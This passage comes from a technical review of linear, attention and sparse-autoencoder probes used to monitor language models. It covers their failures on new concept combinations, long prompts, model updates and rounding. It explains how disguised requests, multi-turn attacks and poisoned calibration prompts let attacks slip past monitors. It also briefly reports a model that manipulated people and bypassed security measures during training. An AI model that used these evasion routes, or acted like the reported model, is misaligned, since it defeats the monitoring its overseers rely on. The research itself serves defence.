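where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, 100 active concepts and ε = 0.5, this is about 1.2%. A monitor for one concept can therefore work well on most combinations even if nobody could read all million concepts linearly.

That result is less reassuring about attacks, because attackers don't choose combinations at random. They can keep trying combinations until interference hides the request. Ordinary combinations may not be random either. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which occur together so often that a model may represent them along similar directions. The overlap helps a probe on most texts about Christmas but not on one about Christmas in July.

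### Three concepts in two dimensions

A small example shows how a probe can be perfect on its training data and fail on a new combination. It is a special case of a model that Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyse. Activations have two entries, and the language model represents three concepts along the directions

a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Concepts 1, 2 and 3 are weapons, role-play and computer code. Two of them are active at a time, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and the monitor should raise an alarm when the strength of weapons, z₁, is above ½. The training data include weapons with role-play and role-play with code, but never weapons with code.

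With enough training data, the only linear boundary without errors belongs to the probe

score = h₁ + 0.58h₂ − 1

where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries of the activation. An alarm goes off when the score is above zero.

| Active concepts | Score | Score when both strengths are 0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and role-play | 2z₁ − 1 | 0.6 | alarm, correct |
| Role-play and code | −z₃ − 1 | −1.8 | no alarm, correct |
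| Weapons and code | 2z₁ − z₃ − 1 | −0.2 | no alarm, wrong |

Learning to ignore role-play has made the probe sensitive to code, which lowers its score. This couldn't show up in training because code appeared only in texts without weapons, where a lower score does no harm. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses half of the weapons questions written as code. It raises no false alarms, so its accuracy on the new pair is 75%.

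The size of the loss depends on the angles between the directions. Let φ be the angle between a₁ and a₂, and θ the angle between a₁ and a₃. With a₁ still twice as long as the others, the score on the new pair is 2z₁ − r·z₃ − 1, where

r = sin(φ + θ − 180°) / sin φ

The probe misses a fraction r/2 of the positive cases when r is at most 1, and a fraction 1 − 1/(2r) when r is larger. In the example, both angles are 120°, so r is 1 and the probe misses half of the positive cases. If φ is 170° and θ is 100°, r is 5.8 and the probe misses 91%.

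No linear probe is perfect on all three pairs, so J in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is above zero. But a probe that raises an alarm whenever h₁ is above 0.75 is about 94% accurate both on weapons with role-play and on weapons with code. A developer could find such a probe by adding examples of the missing pair to the training data, so in this example more varied data fixes most of the problem without any new method.

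A nonlinear method can correct the error completely. When weapons and code are both at 0.8, the activation is (1.2, −0.69), which lies between the directions for weapons and code, so those must be the two active concepts. Solving for the two unknowns then gives z₃ = 0.69/0.87 = 0.8 and z₁ = (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. This calculation requires knowing the three directions, but it doesn't use the training data, so it doesn't matter that the pair is new.

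### Solving for each input separately

With thousands of concepts, nobody can find the active ones by looking at a diagram. Sparse coding finds them by searching for the list z that minimises

½‖h − Wz‖² + λ · Σ|z_i|

for each activation. The two terms are much like the reconstruction error and the L1 penalty in the training of a sparse autoencoder. Here, though, W stays fixed and the search starts again for every input.

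Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (FISTA), which starts with every strength at zero. At each step, it computes the part of the activation that the current strengths don't account for, adjusts all the strengths to reduce that part, and then moves each strength a little towards zero. It also uses momentum to reach the answer sooner.

The dictionary with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows why repeating the search step helps. For the activation (1.2, 1.6), the correct strengths are (0, 0, 2). With λ = 0.1 and a step size of ½, the first step gives (0.55, 0.75, 0.95), which wrongly includes all three directions. These strengths rebuild the activation closely, but they add up to 2.25, and the search can lower the penalty by relying more on the third direction. After about 100 steps without momentum, the strengths are (0, 0, 1.9), with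 the last one 0.1 too low because of the penalty.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder has to produce its list of features in a single pass. The difference between that list and the best one is called the amortisation gap, because the encoder spreads the work of searching over its training instead of doing a new search for each input. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal list for every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the standard encoder, one linear step followed by a simple nonlinear function, must have a gap even in cases that sparse coding can solve.

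A bigger encoder doesn't necessarily help with new combinations. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder in their three-concept model, the encoder recovered the concepts almost perfectly on familiar pairs. But on the new pair, it assigned every activation to concepts that had appeared together in training.

### Experiments with known concepts

To test more concepts, they generated artificial activations from random directions, with 50 to 10,000 concepts. Most experiments had ten concepts active at a time and 5,000 training examples. The task was again to tell whether the strength of concept 1 was above ½. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the test data. Every concept could appear in training, so only the combinations were new.

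FISTA with the true dictionary reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, however many concepts there were, so the activations contained enough information to solve the task. Nobody has the true dictionary of a language model, so the researchers also had FISTA learn one by alternating between estimating the strengths and adjusting the directions. With up to 500 concepts, this reached about 0.92, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe, even though the probe was trained on the true strength of every concept rather than the usual yes-or-no labels.

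With thousands of concepts, the learned dictionary fell behind the linear probe. The researchers scored how well each method recovered the concepts by matching its units to the true concepts and averaging the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. For FISTA with a learned dictionary, the score fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 concepts. It was about equally low on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that the method had failed to learn the directions in the first place.

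Sparse autoencoders did no better than probes on the raw activations at any size. To test whether the encoder or the dictionary was at fault, the researchers kept an autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The recovery score stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary scored 0.75 to 0.95 where learning worked. A better choice of λ raised the score for some autoencoders, for example from 0.25 to 0.4 with 5,000 concepts, but still left it far below the true dictionary's score of about 0.95.

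They conclude that the dictionary is the main obstacle, because no search can make up for its wrong directions. With 5,000 concepts, the average cosine similarity between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35, both for the autoencoders and for FISTA's own dictionary. The ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 latents per input, of which about one was right. TopK autoencoders were an exception at small sizes, with an average similarity of 0.93 for 100 concepts.

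More data helped FISTA but not the autoencoders. With 100 concepts, going from 100 to 1,000 training examples raised FISTA's recovery score from about 0.5 to 0.98. Its accuracy on new combinations reached 0.88, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders levelled off at recovery scores of 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 examples, and the JumpReLU autoencoder got worse.

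The failure with many concepts is harder to interpret. If 5,000 training examples each contain ten of 10,000 concepts, each concept appears in only five examples on average, compared with 100 if there are 500 concepts. The researchers varied the amount of data only in the experiments with 100 concepts, so the collapse at 10,000 may be due to scarce data as much as to the number of concepts. Real dictionaries are trained on far more data, with millions or billions of activations.

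### When a dictionary can be learned at all

Even unlimited data may not be enough to learn separate directions for concepts that always appear together. Suppose weapons and role-play, with directions a₁ and a₂, always occur together and at equal strength in the training data. A single latent along a₁ + a₂ can then reconstruct their contribution to every activation, and is sparser than two separate latents. If a new input combines weapons with code, the dictionary has no separate direction for weapons, and FISTA can't add one because it only computes latent activations for a fixed dictionary.

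In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove more generally that if the data cover every combination of concepts thoroughly, any other dictionary that describes the activations exactly must be larger or use more active concepts for some inputs, and at least twice as many if it is smaller. The guarantee therefore depends on variety that the data lack when a combination is new. A second theorem covers dictionaries that are too small to hold all the concepts. Under weaker conditions, mainly that each concept sometimes appears without each of the others, it predicts that a growing dictionary recovers the most common concepts first.

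Experiments on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search, gave results more favourable to autoencoders than the artificial data did. The dictionaries trained on these models had 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Some general concepts that had disappeared through feature splitting reappeared in the largest dictionaries.

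Agreement between dictionaries would be surprising if most of the learned directions were arbitrary. It doesn't prove that the directions are right, since every dictionary could merge the same two concepts if the texts always combine them. It is also less useful for monitoring than it sounds, because dictionaries recover common concepts first.

### Small gains on real activations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried FISTA with a learned dictionary on the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained a classifier on each method's output for eight text-classification datasets, and the table gives the average accuracy.

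| Input to the classifier | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| FISTA with a learned dictionary of 16,384 directions | 95.79% |
| Raw activations | 95.62% |
| TopK autoencoder latents | 94.63% |

FISTA beat the autoencoder on all eight datasets and the raw activations on six, but it led the raw activations by less than 0.2 percentage points on average. On Pythia, a model with 70 million parameters, it scored 92.38%, compared with 92.21% for both the autoencoder and the raw activations. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, so a properly trained autoencoder might have done better.

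These tests all used in-distribution data, so they show that the method can run on real activations but not how well it works on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues state that no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text, so nobody can yet test the theory's main prediction directly.

Solving for each input also takes far more computation than a linear probe, which uses a few thousand multiplications per token. By the paper's estimate, one step with 16,384 directions takes about 270 million. The 200 steps used in the tests would take about 54 billion, more than 20 times what the language model itself uses for a token.

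Building a few steps of the search into the autoencoder takes less computation than a full search. Vompa tested two such versions on Qwen3 4B by replacing the model's activations with reconstructions. An ordinary TopK autoencoder increased the model's prediction loss by 0.10. A version that picks one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next increased the loss by only 0.04. But a version that refines all the strengths together increased it by 0.13 after 16 steps, which is worse than TopK. More search therefore doesn't always give a better result, and Vompa didn't test either version as a probe.

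### Why a linear probe for harmful intent still worked

The theory seems hard to reconcile with the results of Smith and colleagues, whose linear probe had an AUROC of about 0.999 on harmful requests from new sources. Some of those requests were disguised in ways that didn't appear in the training data, so the test must have included some new combinations. If superposition made linear probes fail badly on every new combination, this probe should have done much worse.

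One explanation is that the three-concept example exaggerates the problem. Three directions in a plane have to overlap a lot, but directions in a space of thousands of dimensions can be nearly perpendicular, so the interference from a new disguise may be small. The varied disguises in the training data probably also helped, since a probe trained on many pairings is less likely to become sensitive to a concept that appears in only one.

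AUROC can also hide this kind of error. In the three-concept example, for r up to 1, the AUROC on the new pair is

AUROC = 1 − r²/24

while the share of positive cases missed at the old threshold is r/2. When r is 1, the probe misses half of them but still has an AUROC of 0.96. An AUROC of 0.999 corresponds to an r of about 0.15 and a miss rate of about 8%, although these figures shouldn't be applied to Gemma.

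The artificial experiments have the same pattern. At the largest sizes, the linear probe's average correlation with the true concepts fell to 0.07, but its AUROC for concept 1 on new combinations was still about 0.93. Detecting one concept well enough to rank inputs is much easier than recovering all of them. The theory is therefore a stronger argument against using linear methods to list everything a model represents than against using a linear probe to detect one concept.

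New combinations of known concepts explain the weakness of SAE probes somewhat better. Smith and colleagues found that replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions hurt probes more on new sources than on old ones, as expected if some of the dictionary's directions were wrong or missing. But rare subjects, unreliable latents and shortcuts could all produce the same result, and only a test with withheld combinations could separate these causes. A developer could build such a test from real prompts, modeled on the three-concept example, and report the catch rate at the original threshold as well as the AUROC.

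## Monitors on real traffic and on updated models

Published tests rarely use messages from real customers, because those messages are private. One exception is a test of the detector that Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, runs on messages to its AI agents. Its result is among the most favourable for SAE probes on unfamiliar inputs.

### Rakuten's detector of personal data

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how the two companies built the detector. Rakuten wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of English and Japanese messages before processing them further. It also wanted to avoid training on its customers' personal data, so language models wrote the training texts. Goodfire had no access to the real messages while training the probes.

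The detector runs on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, which processes each message alongside the model that answers it. The detector therefore can't reuse the main model's activations, but a small model still takes fairly little compute to run. Llama processes the message in sections of up to 128 tokens. At layer 12, an autoencoder with 32,768 latents, trained on English and Japanese web text, encodes each token's activation. A classifier then assigns each token separately to one of the four kinds of personal data or to none, so it needs no pooling.

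Goodfire compared this SAE probe with probes on raw activations and with attention probes on both SAE features and raw activations. It mainly measured recall, the share of personal details that a method finds. Goodfire trained all the methods on synthetic texts, then tested them on similar texts, on a mixture that included texts formatted more like Rakuten's messages, and on real messages. The SAE probe outperformed the other probes and lost considerably less recall on the real messages than the raw-activation probe. Attention probes came closer to the SAE probe but still lost more recall, even after Goodfire tried many settings and several variants.

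A simpler method did at least as well. Goodfire fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text classifier much smaller than Llama, on the same synthetic data. DeBERTa matched the SAE probe when a detection counted only if its boundaries were exactly right, and beat it when finding half of an item's tokens was enough. Goodfire argues that probes are easier to extend. A developer who also wants to detect passport numbers can add another probe to the same Llama model with almost no extra compute, whereas DeBERTa would need retraining or a second copy.

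The SAE probe had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. Among larger models with comparable scores, GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much to run as the probe and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. These savings come from reading a small model's activations. Goodfire notes that they apply equally to probes on raw activations, so they are a reason to use a probe but not to train an SAE.

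### Why the result differs from the public benchmarks

Goodfire was surprised that the SAE probe won, since SAE probes had mostly lost in public comparisons. It suggests that the change from synthetic to real messages may be larger than the changes in earlier studies. That could be true, but in those studies the performance of SAE probes often fell more than that of raw-activation probes when the inputs changed, so a larger change wouldn't obviously favour them.

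Goodfire also points to its smaller dictionary, which has eight latents for every entry of the activation, while most earlier ones had 32. A smaller dictionary should have less feature splitting. But in Goodfire's tests on Japanese text, the SAE probe did better than the raw-activation probe even with 32 latents per entry.

The task seems a better explanation. A phone number is a concrete pattern in a few neighbouring tokens, and a dictionary may well have latents for it, whereas harmful intent depends on the whole request and may not correspond to any small set of latents. The language probably matters too. On texts like the training data, the SAE probe did better on Japanese and on the mixture of languages, but the raw-activation probe did better on English-only text. The Japanese test used a different version of Llama and a different dictionary, so language may not account for the whole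 difference.

The choice of classifier may also have helped the SAE probe. Goodfire used classifiers built from decision trees for both kinds of input, because they worked best. A decision tree compares one input at a time with a threshold. Suppose a token is part of an address when h₁ + h₂ is above 1. A tree needs many steps to approximate this rule from h₁ and h₂, but only one step if a latent already measures their sum. Bricken and colleagues had also found that decision trees work better on latents than on raw activations. The choice of classifier can't be the whole explanation, because the attention probes don't use trees and also did worse than the SAE probe.

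Nobody outside the two companies can check these explanations on the real messages. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells an interpretability platform, Ember, and uses this project to advertise it in *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*. That page gives the savings as 15 to 500 times, not 10 to 500. The result is still useful evidence that an SAE probe can transfer better than other probes on a real task, but it would be more convincing if another team found the same on public data with token-level labels.

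### Very long prompts to Gemini

Goodfire divides messages into short sections partly because activations grow larger as a text goes on, which can make probes unreliable. Short sections are enough to find a phone number, but a request for help with a cyberattack may be recognizable only in context. Kramár and colleagues needed probes that could handle whole prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, some of them about a million tokens long.

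Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. To test them on long prompts, the researchers combined requests with public code repositories until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They put harmful requests at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. An attention probe missed 10% of attacks in short prompts and 88% of attacks in long ones.

A harmful passage affects the score less in a longer prompt because the attention weights must add up to 1, and the additional harmless tokens take a larger share. Each token's weight is proportional to exp(q·h). Suppose a harmful passage has 20 tokens with q·h = 5 and v·h = 3, while all other tokens have q·h = 0 and v·h = −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the passage gets 75% of the weight and the score is about 2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same passage gets only 0.3% of the weight and the score is about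 −1.

Kramár and colleagues first replaced the weighted average with a maximum, in a design they call MultiMax. The probe has several value vectors v_k, called heads, and adds up the highest value that each one reaches:

score = Σ_k max over t of (v_k·h_t)

The formula leaves out a small neural network that the probes first apply to each activation. Adding harmless text can't lower this score, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens is much more likely than a short one to contain an odd token that causes a false alarm.

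The probe they selected for further tests is a compromise. It slides a ten-token window along the text, computes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest result. If the weights in a window are equal, one odd token with a value of 5 among nine with a value of −1 gives an average of −0.4, which is below an alarm threshold of zero. Ten consecutive harmful tokens with a value of 3 give an average of 3, which triggers the alarm however long the rest of the prompt is.

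| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with a maximum at test time | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention within sliding windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
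| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error combines results from nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. The best probes come close to Gemini 2.5 Flash on this measure. The paper's claim that one of them outperforms every language model doesn't match its own results. The uncertainties are large, so small differences between the best methods may not be meaningful.

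### What more varied training data adds

An ordinary attention probe can handle long prompts if its training data includes some. Training on them reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1.3%, slightly less than the sliding windows missed without any long training prompts. But including long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations of million-token prompts don't fit in the processors' memory.

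Even with a new design, the selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were attacks of this kind. The probe also missed 42% of requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, and the training data had no examples of those. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the disguised requests. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs both a good design and varied training data. They add that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

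The probe missed only 2.4% of requests altered with publicly known jailbreaks, although it had not trained on jailbreaks either. A developer therefore can't assume that a probe will work or fail on a new kind of attack, and has to test each kind separately.

A probe's random starting point mattered less than its design. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This typically reduced the test error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design was about four points better than the averaged linear probe. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. It produced designs similar to MultiMax on its own.

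### Combining a probe with a language model

A probe is most likely to be wrong when its score is close to the threshold. Kramár and colleagues therefore used two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- below τ₁, the system accepts the request
- above τ₂, it treats the request as an attack
- between them, a language model decides

This cascade also skips the second check when the probe confidently classifies a request as harmful, whereas the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built runs a second check on every request the probe flags.

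Such a cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts. For example, the probe might be unsure about 80 of 1,000 requests. Suppose that on the other 920, the probe makes 5 mistakes and the language model makes 12, while on the uncertain 80, the probe makes 20 and the language model makes 8. The probe alone would make 25 mistakes and the language model alone 20, but the cascade would make 13, 5 from the probe and 8 from the language model.

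Kramár and colleagues found that the error was lowest when the system passed about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every request had a lower error than Flash alone. They picked these best points using the test data, which may make the results slightly too favourable, though they argue that adjusting a single setting does little harm.

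The cascade can miss unfamiliar attacks. If a disguise lowers a request's score below τ₁, the cascade doesn't send it to the language model, even if that model would easily have recognised the attack. Lowering τ₁ helps only if the operator can run more checks. The cascade therefore depends on the probe giving unfamiliar requests intermediate scores, and nothing in the probe's training ensures that.

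None of the probes in this comparison reads SAE latents, so the comparison sets a standard that SAE probes have yet to meet on this task. On a selection of the public tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled, attention probes reached a median AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.944 for the logistic regression that had already outperformed SAE probes on average. An SAE probe for a production model would have to beat these designs as well as a linear probe on the last token.

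### Learned features in system cards

Developers also use learned features to study a model's behaviour. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes experimenting with sparse autoencoder features as one of several tools for investigating the model.

According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, by using an automated system to flag training transcripts in which features reached the 99th percentile of their activation. The system found episodes in which the model manipulated someone or bypassed security measures. In one example, a feature described as "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them.

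A threshold set at a percentile needs no labels, but it flags a fixed share of cases whether or not anything is wrong. If a system monitored 100 latents and each independently flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, about 63% of harmless transcripts would be flagged at least once. Such a threshold can still be useful for deciding which transcripts a person should read first, but not for blocking requests.

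A post on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, mentions using such features as probes to monitor other transcripts. It also describes two obstacles: even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many features respond to syntax or particular words instead of anything relevant to safety. The uses it describes are closer to searching an archive than to running a monitor, and it doesn't report catch rates and false-alarm rates for them, as Kramár and colleagues do for theirs.

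### Rounding errors while the model runs

The activations for a given text can also change, even if nobody alters the model. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. For example, in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding the two 1s together first gives 258. The order can depend on how many requests the hardware processes together, which varies with demand.

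Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes for film-review sentiment and spam on three models with four to eight billion parameters. Khatri ran each model with different batch sizes and number formats, and checked whether the probe classified each example the same way every time.

When the probe read the last token of the prompt, only 0.076% of its verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. The share rose to 2.8% at the 20th generated token, mostly because the text itself had changed. A tiny rounding difference can decide which of two almost equally likely tokens the model generates, and that may change the rest of the answer. The verdict changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different tokens, compared with only about 0.15% where the recorded tokens matched.

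Verdicts changed about equally often in both directions, so the changes mostly cancelled out in the overall accuracy. At the 20th generated token, accuracy differed by 0.31 percentage points between runs, but the share of verdicts that changed was nine times as large. An operator who has to explain why the system blocked a particular answer should keep the exact text, because running the prompt again may produce a different answer. With a 32-bit format, no verdicts changed in 201,960 comparisons of batch sizes.

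The 16-bit format float16 caused a more serious failure. Some Gemma 3 activations were too large for it and became invalid values (NaN). In standard computer arithmetic, NaN is never above a threshold, so a monitor that raises an alarm only when σ(w·h + b) > τ would then raise no alarm on any request. Such a monitor needs a separate check for invalid scores.

Khatri's tasks were fairly easy, and the batches contained at most 16 requests. A safety probe with a strict threshold would probably change its classification more often on harder inputs. For monitors that read only the prompt, rounding still looks like a minor problem compared with long inputs or new ways of disguising requests.

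### A threshold that no longer fits

Developers also update their models, which can shift a probe's scores much more than rounding does. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates of public models with up to nine billion parameters.

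The largest increase in false alarms came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with the version trained to follow instructions. The false-alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%, but the AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before, but harmless and harmful prompts both scored higher, so many more harmless prompts passed the threshold.

A simple calculation shows how this happens. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the false-alarm rate is

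f = 1 − Φ((τ − μ)/s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 0 and s = 1, a threshold of 2.33 gives 1%. If the update raises every score by 1, the rate becomes 9%. If it also spreads the scores out so that s = 1.2, the rate is about 13%. Applying the same shift and stretch to harmful prompts leaves the AUROC unchanged.

An update can also make a monitor miss more attacks. Between two instruction-trained versions of Mistral 7B, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 74% to 37%, while the AUROC again hardly changed. This is more dangerous than a rise in false alarms, which users would complain about, because an operator may see fewer alarms as an improvement.

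In the first set of tests, which mostly replaced base models with instruction-trained ones, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second set, which mostly compared successive instruction-trained versions, it at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The second set is closer to how commercial chat models are updated, so its figure of three large changes in nine cases is probably more relevant. But the two sets also presented the prompts to the models differently, which may explain part of the gap.

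An operator can detect the problem without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold and running them through the updated model. If far more or fewer than 1% now score above the threshold, the threshold needs resetting. Shire and Kim recomputed it on 1,000 such prompts, which brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Checking the AUROC instead would have missed the problem, because none of the 18 main test cases had a drop in AUROC large enough to need attention by an earlier benchmark's criteria.

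Resetting the threshold doesn't fully restore detection. After the Mistral update with 15% false alarms, the reset probe caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts also need protection. A threshold set for 1% false alarms on 1,000 prompts is close to the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who inserts ten high-scoring harmful prompts can push the threshold above the scores of all the genuine prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then caught less than 2% of attacks.

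Shire and Kim tested linear probes and a small neural network, with similar results, but neither they nor Khatri tested SAE probes. An SAE probe also depends on a dictionary fitted to the old model's activations. An update could shift those activations and change which latents are active, and resetting the final threshold would not correct that.

### Describing activations by their distance from examples

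When a developer switches to a different model, resetting the threshold is no longer enough. The new model's activations may have a different length, and even if the lengths match, the entries won't mean the same thing. Ordinary probes transferred directly between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have activations of equal length, did no better than guessing.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by describing each text by its similarity to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They run the same anchors through both models. For each new text, they join the activations from all layers into one long vector g and measure its angle to the corresponding vector g_i of every anchor:

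r_i = arccos(g·g_i / (‖g‖ ‖g_i‖))

With 300 anchors, each text is represented as a list of 300 angles, regardless of the model's size. The anchors don't need labels for this step, but training the probe on the angles does require labels.

Suppose one model represents a text as (1, 0) and two anchors as (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles between the text and the anchors are 45° and 90°. Another model represents the same text as (0, 2) and the anchors as (−1, 1) and (−1, 0). The coordinates are different but the angles are the same, so a probe trained on the first model's angles also works on the second's. Real models don't match this exactly, and the method works only to the extent that they arrange texts similarly.

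Bakker and Louizos tested it on models with three to twelve billion parameters. Each probe predicted either the correct option in a multiple-choice question, whether a reply would be judged unsafe, or whether a half-written maths solution would turn out correct. The table gives the average AUROC. For the last column, Bakker and Louizos chose which model's probe to transfer by testing the candidates on other models for which they had labels.

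| Task and dataset | Ordinary probe, same model | Probe on angles, same model | Probe on angles from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Correct solution, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

A probe transferred from another model did as well on the maths problems as one trained on the target model, but transferred probes were clearly worse on unsafe replies. A probe trained on the one-billion-parameter Llama worked almost as well on the 70-billion-parameter version as one trained on that version (AUROC 0.948 against 0.960 on MMLU). A developer could therefore do the expensive labelling and testing on a small model, at least for tasks like this one.

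The angles sometimes helped with new data too. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems. On the same model, the probe on angles had an AUROC of 0.753 and the ordinary probe 0.630. When the model changed too, the probe on angles reached 0.705. But for unsafe replies, angles gave no advantage on new data, averaging 0.779 against 0.783 for the ordinary probe. Transfer from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat with a new model fell to 0.651, possibly in part because the Toxic-chat conversations were less similar to the anchors.

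Some transfers failed. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, a transferred probe for maths had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. A probe trained directly on that model reached about 0.785, so the model did contain the information, but in a different arrangement. Unlike the models that supplied the probes, GPT-OSS sends each token through only some of its parts, but Bakker and Louizos could not tell whether this caused the failure. Transferred probes for multiple-choice questions worked well on the same model, so success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another.

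AUROC also makes the transfers look better than they would be in practice. Bakker and Louizos report larger losses when they limit false alarms to 10%, and many monitors need a much stricter limit. An operator could run harmless prompts through the new model and set a new threshold, as Shire and Kim did after updates. That would control false alarms without new labels, but it would not reveal a failure like the one on GPT-OSS, where the probe no longer separates the two classes. The operator would still need some labelled examples from the new model.

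## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A monitor gives every input a score, even one that resembles nothing in its training data. Because the probe's logit, w·h + b, is linear in the activation h, an activation far along w in either direction gets a probability close to 0 or 1, whether or not any training example was nearby. An operator would therefore benefit from a separate novelty score that indicates when to distrust the monitor's score. Features learned without labels could help produce that novelty score even if they don't make the probe more accurate.

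### Distance from the training activations

One simple novelty score measures how far an activation is from the training activations. Let μ be their average and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. The Mahalanobis distance is

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ makes a step count for less in directions where the training activations vary a lot.

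Take activations with two entries, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

D² = (h₁² + h₂² − 1.6·h₁h₂) / 0.36

| Activation | Straight-line distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The activation (1, −1) is the most unusual of the three, although each of its entries is ordinary by itself. The distance can therefore detect some new combinations of familiar values.

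Estimating Σ takes a lot of data. If each activation has 4,096 entries, Σ has no inverse unless it is estimated from at least 4,097 training activations. An operator with a few hundred labelled texts therefore needs to add unlabelled texts from the same source or use a simplified Σ. *TrustMix* (2026) notes that inverting Σ is needed only once per trained model and takes very little computation compared with training. It also found that averaging the distance over several layers worked better in deep networks than using the last layer alone.

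A more serious problem is that the distance adds up variation from thousands of directions, most of them irrelevant to the monitor. On the training data, D² averages about 4,096. If the activations follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of D² is about 90. An input that is three standard deviations from average in one important direction adds only 9 to D², which is too little to notice.

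### Reconstruction error and active latents

A sparse autoencoder provides other signs of novelty. It learns to reconstruct ordinary activations from a few latents, so an activation with unfamiliar content should either have a larger reconstruction error or need more latents, including rare ones. A concept without a latent is a drawback for a probe, but the resulting error can help identify unfamiliar inputs.

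Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine both signs in what they call an energy score:

F(h) = ‖h − ĥ‖²/s + Σ z_i · log((1 − p_i)/p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the dictionary's training data, z_i is the strength of latent i, and p_i is how often that latent fires on the training data. The logarithm is about 2.2 for a latent that fires on one token in ten and 6.9 for one that fires on one in 1,000.

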